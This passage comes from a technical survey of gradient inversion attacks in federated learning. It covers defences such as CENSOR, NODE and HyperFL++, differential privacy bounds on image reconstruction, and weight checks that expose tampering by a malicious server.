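The better objection to the attack is that it may not scale. Wu and colleagues tested it on at most four images per update, and their image models had at most 270,000 weights. Each inversion network learns from one set of model weights, so the attacker presumably has to retrain it as the shared model changes. Training took about an hour and a half for images. Guo and colleagues list larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and several local steps among the factors that weaken the attack. Unlike gradient matching, it is unaffected by the stage of training.

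Guo and colleagues therefore rely mainly on training conditions. They advise designers to avoid the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and to choose more complicated networks. They also advise clients to use larger batches, take several local steps and check the model they receive for tampering. For a simplified version of gradient matching, they prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixel values. Because an upper bound sets no minimum error, the proof can't guarantee protection. Their experiments do support their advice, since attacking one image on a ResNet-50 was less successful than attacking 64 at once on a ResNet-18.

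### Sending a vector at right angles

CENSOR tries to avoid sending anything that resembles the gradient. For each layer, the client draws a random vector r and subtracts the part that points along the true gradient g:

u = r − (⟨r, g⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩) g

where ⟨r, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result u is at right angles to g, and the client rescales it to g's length. It does this 20 times and sends the candidate that lowers its own loss most. A network with millions of weights has a vast number of directions at right angles to any gradient, so one of them should reveal little.

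Zhang and colleagues attacked an untrained ResNet-18 with one image per update, the easiest case for an attacker. Their results are averages over ten images per dataset, so small differences mean little. The table gives the PSNR in decibels on CIFAR-10 for two of their five attacks. GIAS uses an image generator in its search, and attacks of its type can apply a client's defence to their own candidate gradients.

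| Defence | Geiping and colleagues | GIAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| Pruning | 20.3 | 35.7 |
| Soteria | 12.5 | 29.3 |
| CENSOR | 10.3 | 11.0 |

Soteria's protection almost vanished against GIAS, while CENSOR's held. Zhang and colleagues also examine adaptive attacks of their own.

A model may not be able to learn from such updates. A small step along u changes the loss by roughly −η⟨g, u⟩, which is zero because u is perpendicular to the gradient g. For example, if the loss is ½(a² + b²) and the weights are (3, 4), the gradient is also (3, 4) and the loss is 12.5. Subtracting a tenth of the perpendicular vector (4, −3) gives weights of (2.6, 4.3) and raises the loss to 12.625. Ren and Zhang prove that a perpendicular step never lowers a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. They also report an error in CENSOR's defence function that let its updates point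 partly along the true gradient. When they corrected it, training sometimes failed.

CENSOR's published pseudocode has another weakness. It starts with the true gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only with one that lowers the loss. If none of the 20 candidates lowers the loss, the client sends the true gradient without protection. On a convex loss, that would happen every time. The losses of real networks are not convex, but a defence shouldn't fall back on sending the true gradient.

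Zhang and colleagues use CENSOR only for the first few passes over the data, because most attacks in their tests worked only then. That may be a mistake for pretrained models, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues reconstructed better images from them late in training.

### Two defences from November 2026

Ren and Zhang's own method, NODE (near orthogonal gradient projection), keeps the true gradient and adds noise only at right angles to it:

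g′ = g + n, with ⟨g, n⟩ = 0 and ‖n‖ = ‖g‖ tan θ

The angle θ between g′ and g stays fixed. Ren and Zhang set its cosine α to 0.2 or 0.1, which makes the noise about five or ten times as long as the gradient. The update still contains all of g, so training moves in the right direction on average. The noise also shrinks with the gradient, whereas noise of a fixed size dominates late in training.

The loss of accuracy was small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.3% with α at 0.2 and to 89.3% with α at 0.1. On chest X-rays, it fell from 91.2% to 89.8% and 89.3% respectively. NODE also adds little computing time. A pass over CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds, compared with 84 seconds undefended and 9,349 seconds with Soteria.

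Ren and Zhang ran five published attacks on NODE. With α at 0.2, the average SSIM of the reconstructions on CIFAR-10 was 0.096, compared with 0.546 without a defence and 0.220 with 90% pruning. Nearly all of NODE's advantage over pruning comes from one attack, CI-Net, which adjusts the weights of an image generator until the gradients match. CI-Net reached an SSIM of 0.85 against pruning and 0.24 against NODE. Averaged over the other four attacks, the SSIM was 0.062 with pruning and 0.059 with NODE. Guo and colleagues had found that CI-Net works only on networks with sigmoid activations, which Ren and Zhang used to make the attacks stronger. On a network without sigmoid activations, NODE would therefore lose most of its measured privacy advantage over pruning, but keep its slightly better accuracy.

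None of the five attacks was designed to counter NODE, and the accompanying theorem does not cover attacks that are. It bounds the reconstruction error from below by the distance between the altered gradient and the true one, but it assumes that the attacker looks for an image whose ordinary gradient equals the altered one. If a client reversed the sign of every entry, the theorem would give a large lower bound on the error, even though an attacker who knew about the reversal could undo it.

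Both projection methods also seem to let an attacker with a list of photographs check whether a client trained on one of them, by comparing each photograph's gradient with the update. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of attacker as a threat to earlier defences. With NODE, the right photograph's gradient has a cosine of exactly 0.2 with the update, while a random direction in a network of ten million weights would have a cosine of around 0.0003. With CENSOR as described, the right gradient is exactly perpendicular to the update in every layer, while the others are only approximately perpendicular. Picking a photograph from a list is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, but it can be just as damaging. Such identification is also hard to reconcile with Ren and Zhang's argument that NODE offers the same differential privacy as ordinary noise.

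The other defence changes what the clients train. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the same group as the 2025 comparison, presents HyperFL++. Each client has a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a private list of numbers, the client's embedding, and produces the weights of the layers that extract features from an image. A private classifier then labels the image. Clients send only the hypernetwork's weights, so the server has neither the embedding nor the classifier.

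Guo, Huang and colleagues write that this "breaks the direct connection" between the shared weights and the data. The chain rule suggests otherwise. If the hypernetwork's last layer produces the weights θ = Σᵣ hᵣφᵣ, where the φᵣ are rows of shared weights and the hᵣ are private numbers derived from the embedding, then

∂L/∂φᵣ = hᵣ · ∂L/∂θ

Each row's gradient is the ordinary gradient of the feature layers multiplied by a single number, and the attack of Geiping and colleagues ignores a gradient's length anyway. HyperFL++ obscures this relationship by storing each row as two shorter lists, so the server sees combinations of the entries. The hidden classifier also remains an obstacle. An adaptive attacker would treat the classifier and embedding as further unknowns. Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that this search would be practically impossible, but they didn't try it. They tested only the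 standard attack of Geiping and colleagues, on single images, and the PSNR of its reconstructions on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.2 to 8.3 decibels.

Accuracy with the defence was higher than with FedAvg in seven of eight settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, where it was 74.8%, compared with 76.2% for FedAvg. Some of the gain must come from letting each client keep its own classifier, since most clients' data came mainly from a few classes. An undefended method that also adapts the model to each client reached 80.1% in the CIFAR-10 setting with 100 clients, which makes the loss of accuracy from the defence look larger.

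The table below collects the results. Accuracy losses are in percentage points on CIFAR-10, and a negative loss is a gain. The losses for pruning and mixing come from Huang and colleagues, and those for Soteria and NODE come from Ren and Zhang. Error is the mean squared error on LeNet in tests by Wu and colleagues. The rows come from different experiments, so they are a poor guide to which defence is best. Cells are empty where there is no test to report.

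| Method | Accuracy cost | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 99% | 4.8 | Error 0.043 | Error 0.029 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 9.8 | Stops the attack | |
| Signs only | | Error 0.091 | Error 0.014 |
| Gaussian noise | 31 in the 2019 test by Zhu and colleagues | Error 0.124 | Error 0.012 |
| Soteria | 2.0 | 12.5 dB, against 26.3 undefended | 29.3 dB, against 30.4 undefended |
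| MixUp, four images | 1.1 | | Images recognisable |
| InstaHide, four images | 3.3 | | Outlines visible in batches of 32 |
| InstaHide and 90% pruning | 7.3 | | Almost unrecognisable in batches of 32 |
| CENSOR | Training may fail once corrected | 10.3 dB, against 26.3 undefended | Tested by its designers |
| NODE | 0.9 to 1.9 | SSIM 0.06 to 0.10, against 0.55 undefended | |
| HyperFL++ | −1.8 to 1.5 | 8.3 dB, against 16.2 undefended | |

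## Differential privacy and the limits it sets on reconstruction

The noise described in the previous section has no guarantee, so a test can show only that a particular attack failed. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. The protection it gives depends on the amount of noise, and researchers disagree about how much noise is enough.

### The definition and the training step

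A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that one example can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance for failure, δ, which is usually less than one divided by the number of examples. The factor e^ε is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that a patient's scan was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the trained model can make the attacker at most 73% sure when ε is 1, and at most 99.97% sure when ε is 8.

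No later processing of the output can weaken the guarantee. An adaptive attack may get closer to the limit than a standard one but can't exceed it.

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe its step. The algorithm includes each example in the batch with probability q, computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one, shortens any gradient longer than a set length C, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise:

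g̃ = Σ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, C²σ²I), where clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Clipping with C = 1 shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. The noise on every entry has standard deviation Cσ. Without clipping, an unusual example could have a gradient long enough to stand out above any fixed amount of noise, so there would be no privacy guarantee.

After T steps, ε is roughly q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ. If q is 0.01, T is 10,000, δ is 0.00001 and σ is 1, then ε is about 3.4, and doubling σ halves it. Software can compute tighter values numerically. Batch normalisation is incompatible with this scheme, which needs a separate gradient for each example.

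In federated learning, the protected unit can also be a whole client. The procedure then clips each client's entire update, and the guarantee covers all of that client's data.

### Who adds the noise

Suppose 100 clients send updates clipped to length 1, and the privacy target calls for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With central noise, the server adds up the clipped updates and adds noise to the sum before it passes on the new model. This protects clients from one another and from anyone who gets hold of the model later. The curious participant who recovered sentences from the average of other clients' gradients would see only noisy averages. Central noise does not protect clients from the server, which receives every update before adding the noise.

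With local noise, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its own update before sending it. This protects against both passive and malicious servers, provided that the client's own software clips the gradient, because clipping caps the gradient's length whatever model produced it. Local noise also reduces accuracy, because the variances add up. The noise in the sum of 100 updates has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and in the sum of 10,000 it is 100.

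Distributed noise mostly avoids that problem. Each of the 100 clients adds noise of only 0.1, so the sum has noise of 1, as in the central version. This much noise barely disguises a single client's update, so this version needs secure aggregation to keep the server from seeing updates individually. Silenced clients still add their noise, so the guarantee still holds when clients are silenced, but clients who collude with the server can leave theirs out. If the server secretly runs 90 of the clients, the ten honest ones together add noise of only about 0.32.

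A hospital with thousands of patients can also run DP-SGD on its own patients' data and send the server only the noisy result. The noise then has to hide one patient among the hospital's others, which takes much less noise than hiding the hospital's whole contribution. The bounds below apply directly to this case, with the server as the attacker. If the server adds the noise instead, they apply only to attackers outside the server.

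### From a guarantee to a bound

The definition concerns membership, that is, whether an example was in the data. Turning it into a bound on reconstruction takes one more ingredient, the attacker's chance of guessing right without seeing the model at all. Call this chance κ. If training had left out the target, the output would say nothing about it and the attacker would still succeed with probability at most κ. Including the target can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. So, when δ is zero, no attack succeeds with probability greater than

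κ · e^ε

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where the attacker wants only the four digits on the number plate. There are 10,000 combinations, so κ is 0.0001 if all are equally likely. With an ε of 4 the attacker succeeds at most 0.5% of the time, and with an ε of 8 at most 30%. If the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to ten possibilities, the bound for an ε of 4 is 546%, so it doesn't limit the attacker's success.

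Balle, Cherubin and Hayes had defined a general form of this idea in 2022, called reconstruction robustness. A procedure is reconstruction robust if no attack can reconstruct the target to within a chosen error η with probability greater than γ.

### A tighter bound and an attack that nearly reaches it

Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Meta studied how close real attacks could come to such limits. They assume an attacker who knows every training example except the target, sees the noisy gradient from every step, and has a shortlist of equally likely candidates that includes the target. With two candidates, the task is much like inferring membership, and it becomes harder as the number of candidates grows.

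Instead of starting from ε, they worked out the bound from the noise itself. When every example takes part in every step, their result comes down to

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. An attacker who picks blindly from ten candidates is right 10% of the time, and the top 10% of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The target's contribution moves the curve up by √T/σ standard deviations. After one step with σ = 1, 38.9% of the curve lies above the old mark, so the attacker succeeds at most 38.9% of the time. After ten steps, the figure is 97.0%. The formula from 2022 gives 52% after one step and no limit at all after ten.

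An attack built to test the bound takes each noisy gradient, subtracts what the known examples contributed, and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the remainder over the whole of training. On CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, its success rate came very close to the bound when ε was 1, 10 and 100, so the bound cannot be lowered much in those settings. The gap widened with larger ε and more candidates, though the bound remained fairly tight for up to 1,024 candidates when ε was below 10.

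They then kept ε at 4 and the number of steps at 100, and varied the share of the data in each batch, adjusting the noise to compensate. These tests used handwritten digits and, again, ten candidates.

| Share of the data in each batch | Bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the attack gained about 5 points over chance in one case and 22 in the other, with the same ε. Each procedure has a curve that relates an attacker's false alarms to their hits, and a value of ε with its δ determines only part of that curve. Two procedures with the same ε and δ can therefore differ in the region that matters for picking one candidate out of ten. Judging a system's resistance to reconstruction requires knowing its batch share, noise and number of steps as well as its ε.

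### An attacker with no list of candidates

A server that tampers with the model usually has no shortlist. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, consider an attacker who can choose the network, its settings and its loss function, but knows nothing about the data except how many numbers an example contains. They let this attacker use a model whose gradient is simply the input. Without noise, the reconstruction is perfect. With DP-SGD, the attacker gets the input multiplied by a clipping factor β, plus noise, and the expected mean squared error is

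(1 − β)² · mean(x²) + C²σ² ≥ C²σ²

This floor is easy to compute before training, but it describes an attacker who accepts the noisy image as it is. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and C = σ = 1, the floor is 1, yet an attacker who ignores the model and guesses mid-grey for every pixel has an error of at most 0.25. Bourne and Allison (2026) raise the same objection to a similar bound from 2022 in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*.

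The paper's other measure holds up better because brightness doesn't affect it. It is the correlation between the reconstruction and the original, which for an input of N numbers is at most about

1 / √(1 + Nσ²/T)

if the attacker averages T noisy copies. For an input of 1,000 numbers with σ = 1, the correlation is at most 3.2% after one step and 10.0% after ten. Those are the settings in which an attacker with ten candidates could succeed 38.9% and 97.0% of the time. After ten steps, then, one attacker can almost certainly pick the right example from a list, while the other has little but static. After 100,000 steps at the same noise level, the static has averaged out and the correlation can reach 99.5%.

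Making inputs larger makes them harder to reconstruct, but an attacker can match them just as easily. With 100,000 numbers and a single step, the correlation limit drops to 0.3%, while the matching attacker still gets 38.9%. Larger batches give limited protection because an attacker who designs the model can try to keep the examples separate, so Ziller, Riess and colleagues recommend assessing a defence on one example at a time. They also say their results may be too optimistic for images, because an attacker may have a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, which could recover a picture from what looks like static.

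### Bounds on what people would recognise

In October 2026, Bourne and Allison at the University of Bristol published a bound on reconstruction that holds against an attacker who knows every training example except the one being reconstructed, sees the model after every step, and knows the distribution from which the data came. The bound covers every reconstruction method this attacker might use.

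It combines two quantities. The first is the leakage γ, an upper limit on the number of bits that training reveals about one example, which depends only on the batch shares and the noise. The other is the entropy h, which measures how uncertain the example was beforehand, and which they estimate from sample data with 95% confidence. If z is the example, written as m numbers, and ẑ is the reconstruction, then, apart from a technical correction,

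average of ‖z − ẑ‖² ≥ (m/2πe) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

The lower bound rises with uncertainty and falls with leakage. The numbers in z can be pixels or the internal features used to compute LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. Bourne and Allison believe theirs is the first lower bound stated directly in LPIPS.

They report the ratio of the smallest possible error to the error of the best guess made without seeing the model, which for pixels is the average image. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful, and 0 means there is no guarantee. They calculated it for CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, with a model trained to predict whether a face is labelled "male".

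| ε | Leakage at most, in bits | Accuracy | Ratio, pixels | Ratio, LPIPS features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 92.3% | 0.888 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 95.7% | 0.696 | 0.801 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 96.1% | 0.513 | 0.588 |
| 32 | 13.3 | 96.7% | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| 64 | 33.2 | 96.3% | 0 | 0 |
| No privacy | | 97.1% | | |

An ε of 16, which practitioners usually call weak, still guarantees that on average no attacker can get the pixel error below about half that of guessing the average face. At this ε, the model loses one percentage point of accuracy.

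However, it doesn't show that the faces would be unrecognisable. The LPIPS distance is the square of the error in the table, and the best guess in feature space is only about 0.14 away from a typical face. The guaranteed distance is therefore about 0.09 for an ε of 8 and 0.05 for an ε of 16. Both are below 0.1, the threshold that Du and colleagues used for an unrecognisable image. The two studies may not have set up the measure in the same way, but the comparison suggests that these guarantees are too weak to ensure that a face is unrecognisable.

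Real attacks reconstructed images much less accurately than the bound permits. Bourne and Allison adapted the matching attack of Hayes and colleagues to blend 44,000 other faces, weighting each by how well it fits the noisy gradients. With a leakage of 8 bits, the attack's pixel error was 77% of the best blind guess's error after one full-batch step and 84% after 100 small-batch steps, while the bound was 37%. Much of the gap arises because the bound's calculation splits an image into small blocks and applies the whole leakage to each block.

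A zero in the table therefore means that nobody has proved anything at that setting, not that an attack works. Still, 13 bits are enough in principle to pick one number plate out of 10,000, and 33 bits to pick one person out of more than eight billion, though the bits DP-SGD leaks come in a much less convenient form. The bound is also an average over the population, so it doesn't rule out a more accurate reconstruction of an unusual face.

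### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy is small for CelebA because the task is easy and the dataset has many faces, but it can be severe on other datasets. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models on three medical datasets. RadImageNet has 1.3 million scans and 165 possible findings, HAM10000 has 10,000 photographs of skin lesions that may need immediate treatment, and the liver dataset has only 131 CT scans. They scored models on the first two datasets by Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 100% for perfect ones. For liver tumours they used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted tumour and the true one.

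| Task and source | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Largest ε tested | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer of a pretrained network (Hayes and colleagues) | 61.9% | 89.1% (ε = 10) | 91.3% (ε = 100) | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch (Bourne and Allison) | 18.7% | 65.5% | 76.5% (ε = 64) | 90.5% |
| RadImageNet (Ziller and colleagues (2023)) | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% (ε = 10¹²) | 71.8% |
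| HAM10000 (Ziller and colleagues (2023)) | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% (ε = 10⁹) | 51.7% |
| Liver tumours (Ziller and colleagues (2023)) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% (ε = 10⁹) | 28.4% |

Pretraining on public images greatly reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy, as the two CIFAR-10 rows suggest. Bourne and Allison didn't tune their settings for each ε, so better results are possible. More accuracy is lost on a small dataset, because fewer examples share the same noise. With 131 scans and an ε of 8, the model can hardly find tumours.

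Reported values of ε also slightly understate the privacy loss. Researchers usually train many times to find good settings, and each run on the private data leaks a little more. By convention, they count only the last run. Bourne and Allison follow this convention but explain how to add up the leakage from the whole search.

### Whether a very large epsilon protects anyone

The right-hand columns of the table are central to a dispute. With an ε of a billion, the models for skin lesions and liver tumours performed as well as models trained without differential privacy. In theory, an ε this large gives no meaningful guarantee, because e to the power of a billion is too large to be a useful bound, and Ziller, Mueller and colleagues put the worst-case risk of reconstruction at 100%. But what they call a realistic attack, in which the attacker can manipulate the model but has no access to the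 data, succeeded against 0% of the images, compared with 100% when no noise was added. They conclude that very large budgets can make reconstruction impossible with almost no loss of performance, and that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent.

The correlation formula makes the result plausible. In the skin-lesion test at that ε, σ was 0.02. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a clipped gradient of length C spread over all of them has a typical entry of about 0.0026C. The noise is nearly eight times as large, so a single noisy copy has a correlation of at most 13% with the original. If the attacker could average 100 such copies, the limit would rise to 79%.

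Hayes and colleagues also tested an attack that had no shortlist but combined the gradients from every step. It began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Those thresholds are far above what privacy researchers usually recommend, which supports the general case for large budgets. But they are also far below a billion, so the 0% from the medical tests can't be a general rule.

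Defenders of large budgets can argue that the attacker in these tests knew every other training example and that the images were tiny. This argument is weaker in federated learning, because a server attacking a client that trains on a single image has no other examples to subtract. The medical tests also counted a reconstruction as successful only if its SSIM exceeded 0.8. Carletti and colleagues' warning about similarity scores applies, because a reconstructed scan could fall short of 0.8 and still reveal a good deal.

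Another objection concerns the attacker's general knowledge of images. It comes partly from researchers who had also worked on the case for large budgets. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a diffusion model, as Ziller, Riess and colleagues had suggested. They found that this knowledge significantly improves reconstruction from DP-SGD, and that the bounds available at the time modelled the risk poorly. The benefit depended strongly on how closely the attacker's images resembled the target, so an attacker with a generator trained on holiday photographs may gain little against liver scans.

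Attackers may also know something about the particular person. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, argue that under realistic assumptions, reconstruction robustness can give misleading estimates of risk and attacks can exceed its claimed bounds. This might happen in the number plate example if a neighbour remembers three of the four digits. An engineer who sets κ at 1 in 10,000 gets a bound of 0.5% for an ε of 4, but the neighbour's real κ is 1 in 10, so that bound does not apply to the neighbour.

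Ziller, Mueller and colleagues consider worst-case attackers irrelevant in practice, since someone who already has the target image has no reason to reconstruct it. That argument is fair for a whole scan, but not for a number plate, a diagnosis or a postcode. Anyone can list the possible values of these without having seen the record, so the realistic attacker is one who already has a list of candidates.

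In practice, attacks on short secrets succeed less often than the bounds allow. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) describes attempts to recover the sex recorded in rows of census survey data. The best attack was right 65% of the time, and the upper bound was 84%. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so neither figure is much evidence of how well the noise protects a longer secret. The paper warns that a high rate of lucky guesses can make an attack on private data look more successful than it is.

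Hiding membership, meaning whether a person's data was used in training, is a separate problem from preventing reconstruction. Advocates of a large ε accept that it leaves membership unprotected. That may not matter on a social network, where everyone can see who has an account, but when all the participants in a study have the same disease, revealing that someone took part also reveals their diagnosis.

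A result from September 2026 offers a more principled way to say how large is too large. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, measure the budget by ρ, a relative of ε for which a value of about 1 corresponds to an ε of 8. They prove that if an example consists of d roughly independent numbers, no attack can reconstruct it accurately while ρ is far below d. They also describe an attack on a simple linear model that succeeds once ρ is far above d. For data that follows a bell curve in every direction, their bound on the mean squared error, as a share of the data's own variance, is

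e^(−2ρ/d)

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. If they were all independent, a ρ of 300, or an ε of about 400, would still leave a reconstruction error of at least 82%. This is good evidence that budgets far above 10 can protect against reconstruction.

But the pixels of a photograph aren't independent. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that when the data varies in only s directions, the transition moves from d to s. If a set of scans varied in just 50 directions, the same ρ of 300 would guarantee an error of less than a thousandth of a percent. A budget that is safe for varied photographs may therefore be unsafe for chest X-rays, which differ much less from one another.

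## Hand-made changes to the model and the checks that expose them

Unlike the noise added for differential privacy, weight checks and gradient checks don't lower the model's accuracy, but they detect tampering only if it leaves a trace that the client can recognise. The first malicious-server attacks left many traces because their designers set the weights by hand. Three of these attacks, from 2021 and 2022, work even if every client receives the same model, so clients can't expose them by comparing the models they receive.

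### An added layer near the input

A linear layer leaks its input, but in an image classifier that input is usually a processed summary of the photograph. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, insert a new linear layer at the front of the network, where it receives the photograph itself.

Every neuron in the added layer measures the same property, such as average brightness, but each responds above a different threshold. Suppose a batch has three photographs with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three neurons respond above 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron's gradient contains all three photographs, and the second neuron's contains only the two brighter ones. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darkest photograph. This works for any photograph whose brightness is the only one between two neighbouring thresholds.

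Fowl and colleagues put a layer with 128 such neurons in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. About 66% of the reconstructions were closer to their originals than to any other photograph of the same class. With gradient matching on the unaltered network, 6% were. On text, a layer with 512 neurons revealed 110 of 128 sentences perfectly.

For photographs of this size, 128 neurons need about 19 million weights, more than all of ResNet-18. A smaller version with two neurons recovers only one photograph at a time and adds less than 3% to the model's size. Fowl and colleagues used it to extract an exact copy of one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs. Secure aggregation hides which client the photograph came from but doesn't prevent its recovery, because only the total number of examples matters, whether they come from one client or many.

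The attack leaves two traces. The model has a layer it shouldn't have, and all the neurons in that layer have the same weights.

### Neurons that rarely respond

The attack in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's weights without adding layers. It shifts each neuron's weights slightly towards negative values, so that most inputs fail to activate it. This increases the number of neurons that respond to only one example in the batch. Untampered networks also have such neurons, but fewer of them.

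They tested the attack on batches of 100 ImageNet photographs and a layer with 1,000 neurons. With ordinary random weights, 4.4% of the active neurons responded to only one photograph each, and a passive server could extract 21.8% of the batch exactly. The altered weights raised the first figure to 51.4% and the second to 45.7%. On film reviews, they raised the share extracted from 25% to 65%.

Taking several local training steps gave no protection in networks made only of linear layers, but averaging over more data did help. On handwritten digits, the attack extracted 54% of the examples from one batch of 100, but only 2% from the average of 20 such batches. Unlike the attack that adds a layer, this one therefore becomes much less effective under secure aggregation, unless the server also suppresses the other clients' updates.

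The attack needs a linear layer that receives the original input. In an image classifier, the server has to turn the convolutions before that layer into filters that pass the image through unchanged. These filters are much easier to spot than the tilted weights.

### A final layer emptied of its weights

The third attack, from *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), alters only the last layer of a classifier. It sets most of that layer's weights to zero, so that only examples from one chosen class send a sizeable gradient back into the rest of the network. If the batch has one example of that class, its gradient dominates the update. The server then reconstructs the example with an existing attack, as if the client had trained on it alone.

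When several examples share the class, a second version separates them by a single internal feature. A server that can query the same client repeatedly narrows the selection each round. With 256 images of one class, it needed eight rounds on average to isolate a single image, which is realistic for a hospital that takes part in every round. For phones that take part only once, the server first learns the feature's typical values from other clients. This isolated exactly one image in 39% of ten-image batches.

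The quality of the reconstructed image still depends on the attack that follows the isolation step. On a ResNet-18 with batches of 32, the best reconstruction in each batch averaged 17.4 decibels with isolation and 14.0 with gradient matching alone. On a simplified vision transformer with batches of 256, it averaged 21.5 decibels with isolation and 8.4 without it. Images with extreme feature values are the easiest to isolate, so Wen and colleagues warn that the attack may most affect people from under-represented groups.

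The final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has 512,000 weights. The first version of the attack sets all but 512 of them to zero, and the second all but one, so a client could detect either by counting zeros.

### Layers the client did not expect

A client that defines the model in its own software has some protection against added layers, even if it doesn't check for them. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that the standard PyTorch and TensorFlow functions for loading weights compare the incoming weights with the model the client has defined. If the server sends weights for an unknown layer, the software either stops with an error or ignores them, and the attack fails in both cases. The same protection applies to LOKI, which also depends on added layers.

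The protection disappears if the server supplies the model's design as well as its weights, because the client then has no independent definition to compare with. Fowl and colleagues had this situation in mind when they described services that let outside organisations train models of their own design on other people's devices through an established protocol.

It also doesn't help when the model already has a large linear layer near the input, as many models for tables and text do. The server then only has to change that layer's weights, and it can do this in a single round after any number of normal training rounds. A client therefore has to repeat any weight check every time it receives a model.

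### Filters that pass their input on

A convolution filter normally combines neighbouring pixels to detect edges or textures. A filter that copies its input has one non-zero entry and zeros everywhere else. Garov and colleagues propose a simple score for each filter in the first convolutional layer:

largest absolute entry / sum of the other absolute entries

A filter with nine equal entries scores 1/8, and a pure copying filter scores infinity. Garov and colleagues measured 12 networks, eight trained honestly and four they had trained for their attack, SEER. All 12 scored below 0.3.

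Boenisch and colleagues had suggested two ways for the server to disguise its changes. It can replace the 1 with another constant, but this doesn't affect the score, which is infinite for any constant. It can also surround the copying filters with random ones. This would lower the layer's average score, so the client should look at the highest score instead.

Adding noise to the zeros doesn't help the server much either. A three-by-three filter for colour images has 27 entries. If one is 1 and the other 26 are 0.01, the score is still 3.8. To lower the score to 0.3, the server would have to make the other entries add up to more than three times the main one, and the filter would no longer copy the picture cleanly.

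Garov and colleagues estimate that making a ResNet-18 pass its input through would mean changing about 98% of its weights. That looks high, because skip connections already carry the input past most of the convolutions in this type of network. Boenisch and colleagues attacked the related ResNet-20 by altering the first convolution and zeroing the filters whose output joins a skip connection. In a ResNet-18, the corresponding layers hold a little over half of the weights. But whole layers of zeros are at least as easy to spot as filters that copy their input.

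Copying also works badly in practice. Most image classifiers shrink the picture as it passes through, so the linear layer at the end receives a smaller version. Garov and colleagues tested an attack of this type from 2023 on 100 batches of 128 small photographs. It succeeded on 5% of them, and the checks detected every success.

### Patterns in linear layers

The repeated weights in the added layer are easy to see. When Wang and Li plotted them, all 128 neurons had identical weights, and their biases, except the first, fell in steady steps. Fowl and colleagues considered a check based on rank, the number of independent rows in the layer's table of weights, which is 1 if every row is the same. They pointed out that a server can raise the rank by changing a few entries or mixing in ordinary neurons, and concluded that defenders cannot protect themselves by analysing the model.

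That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because rank is an unusually fragile test. The rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0.9) have rank 2, just as two unrelated rows would, but their cosine similarity is 0.999. In an untrained layer with thousands of inputs, two rows typically have a similarity near zero. A search for nearly parallel rows would catch many disguises that a rank check misses, though it would need a threshold that untampered trained layers rarely cross. Fowl and colleagues don't test such a search.

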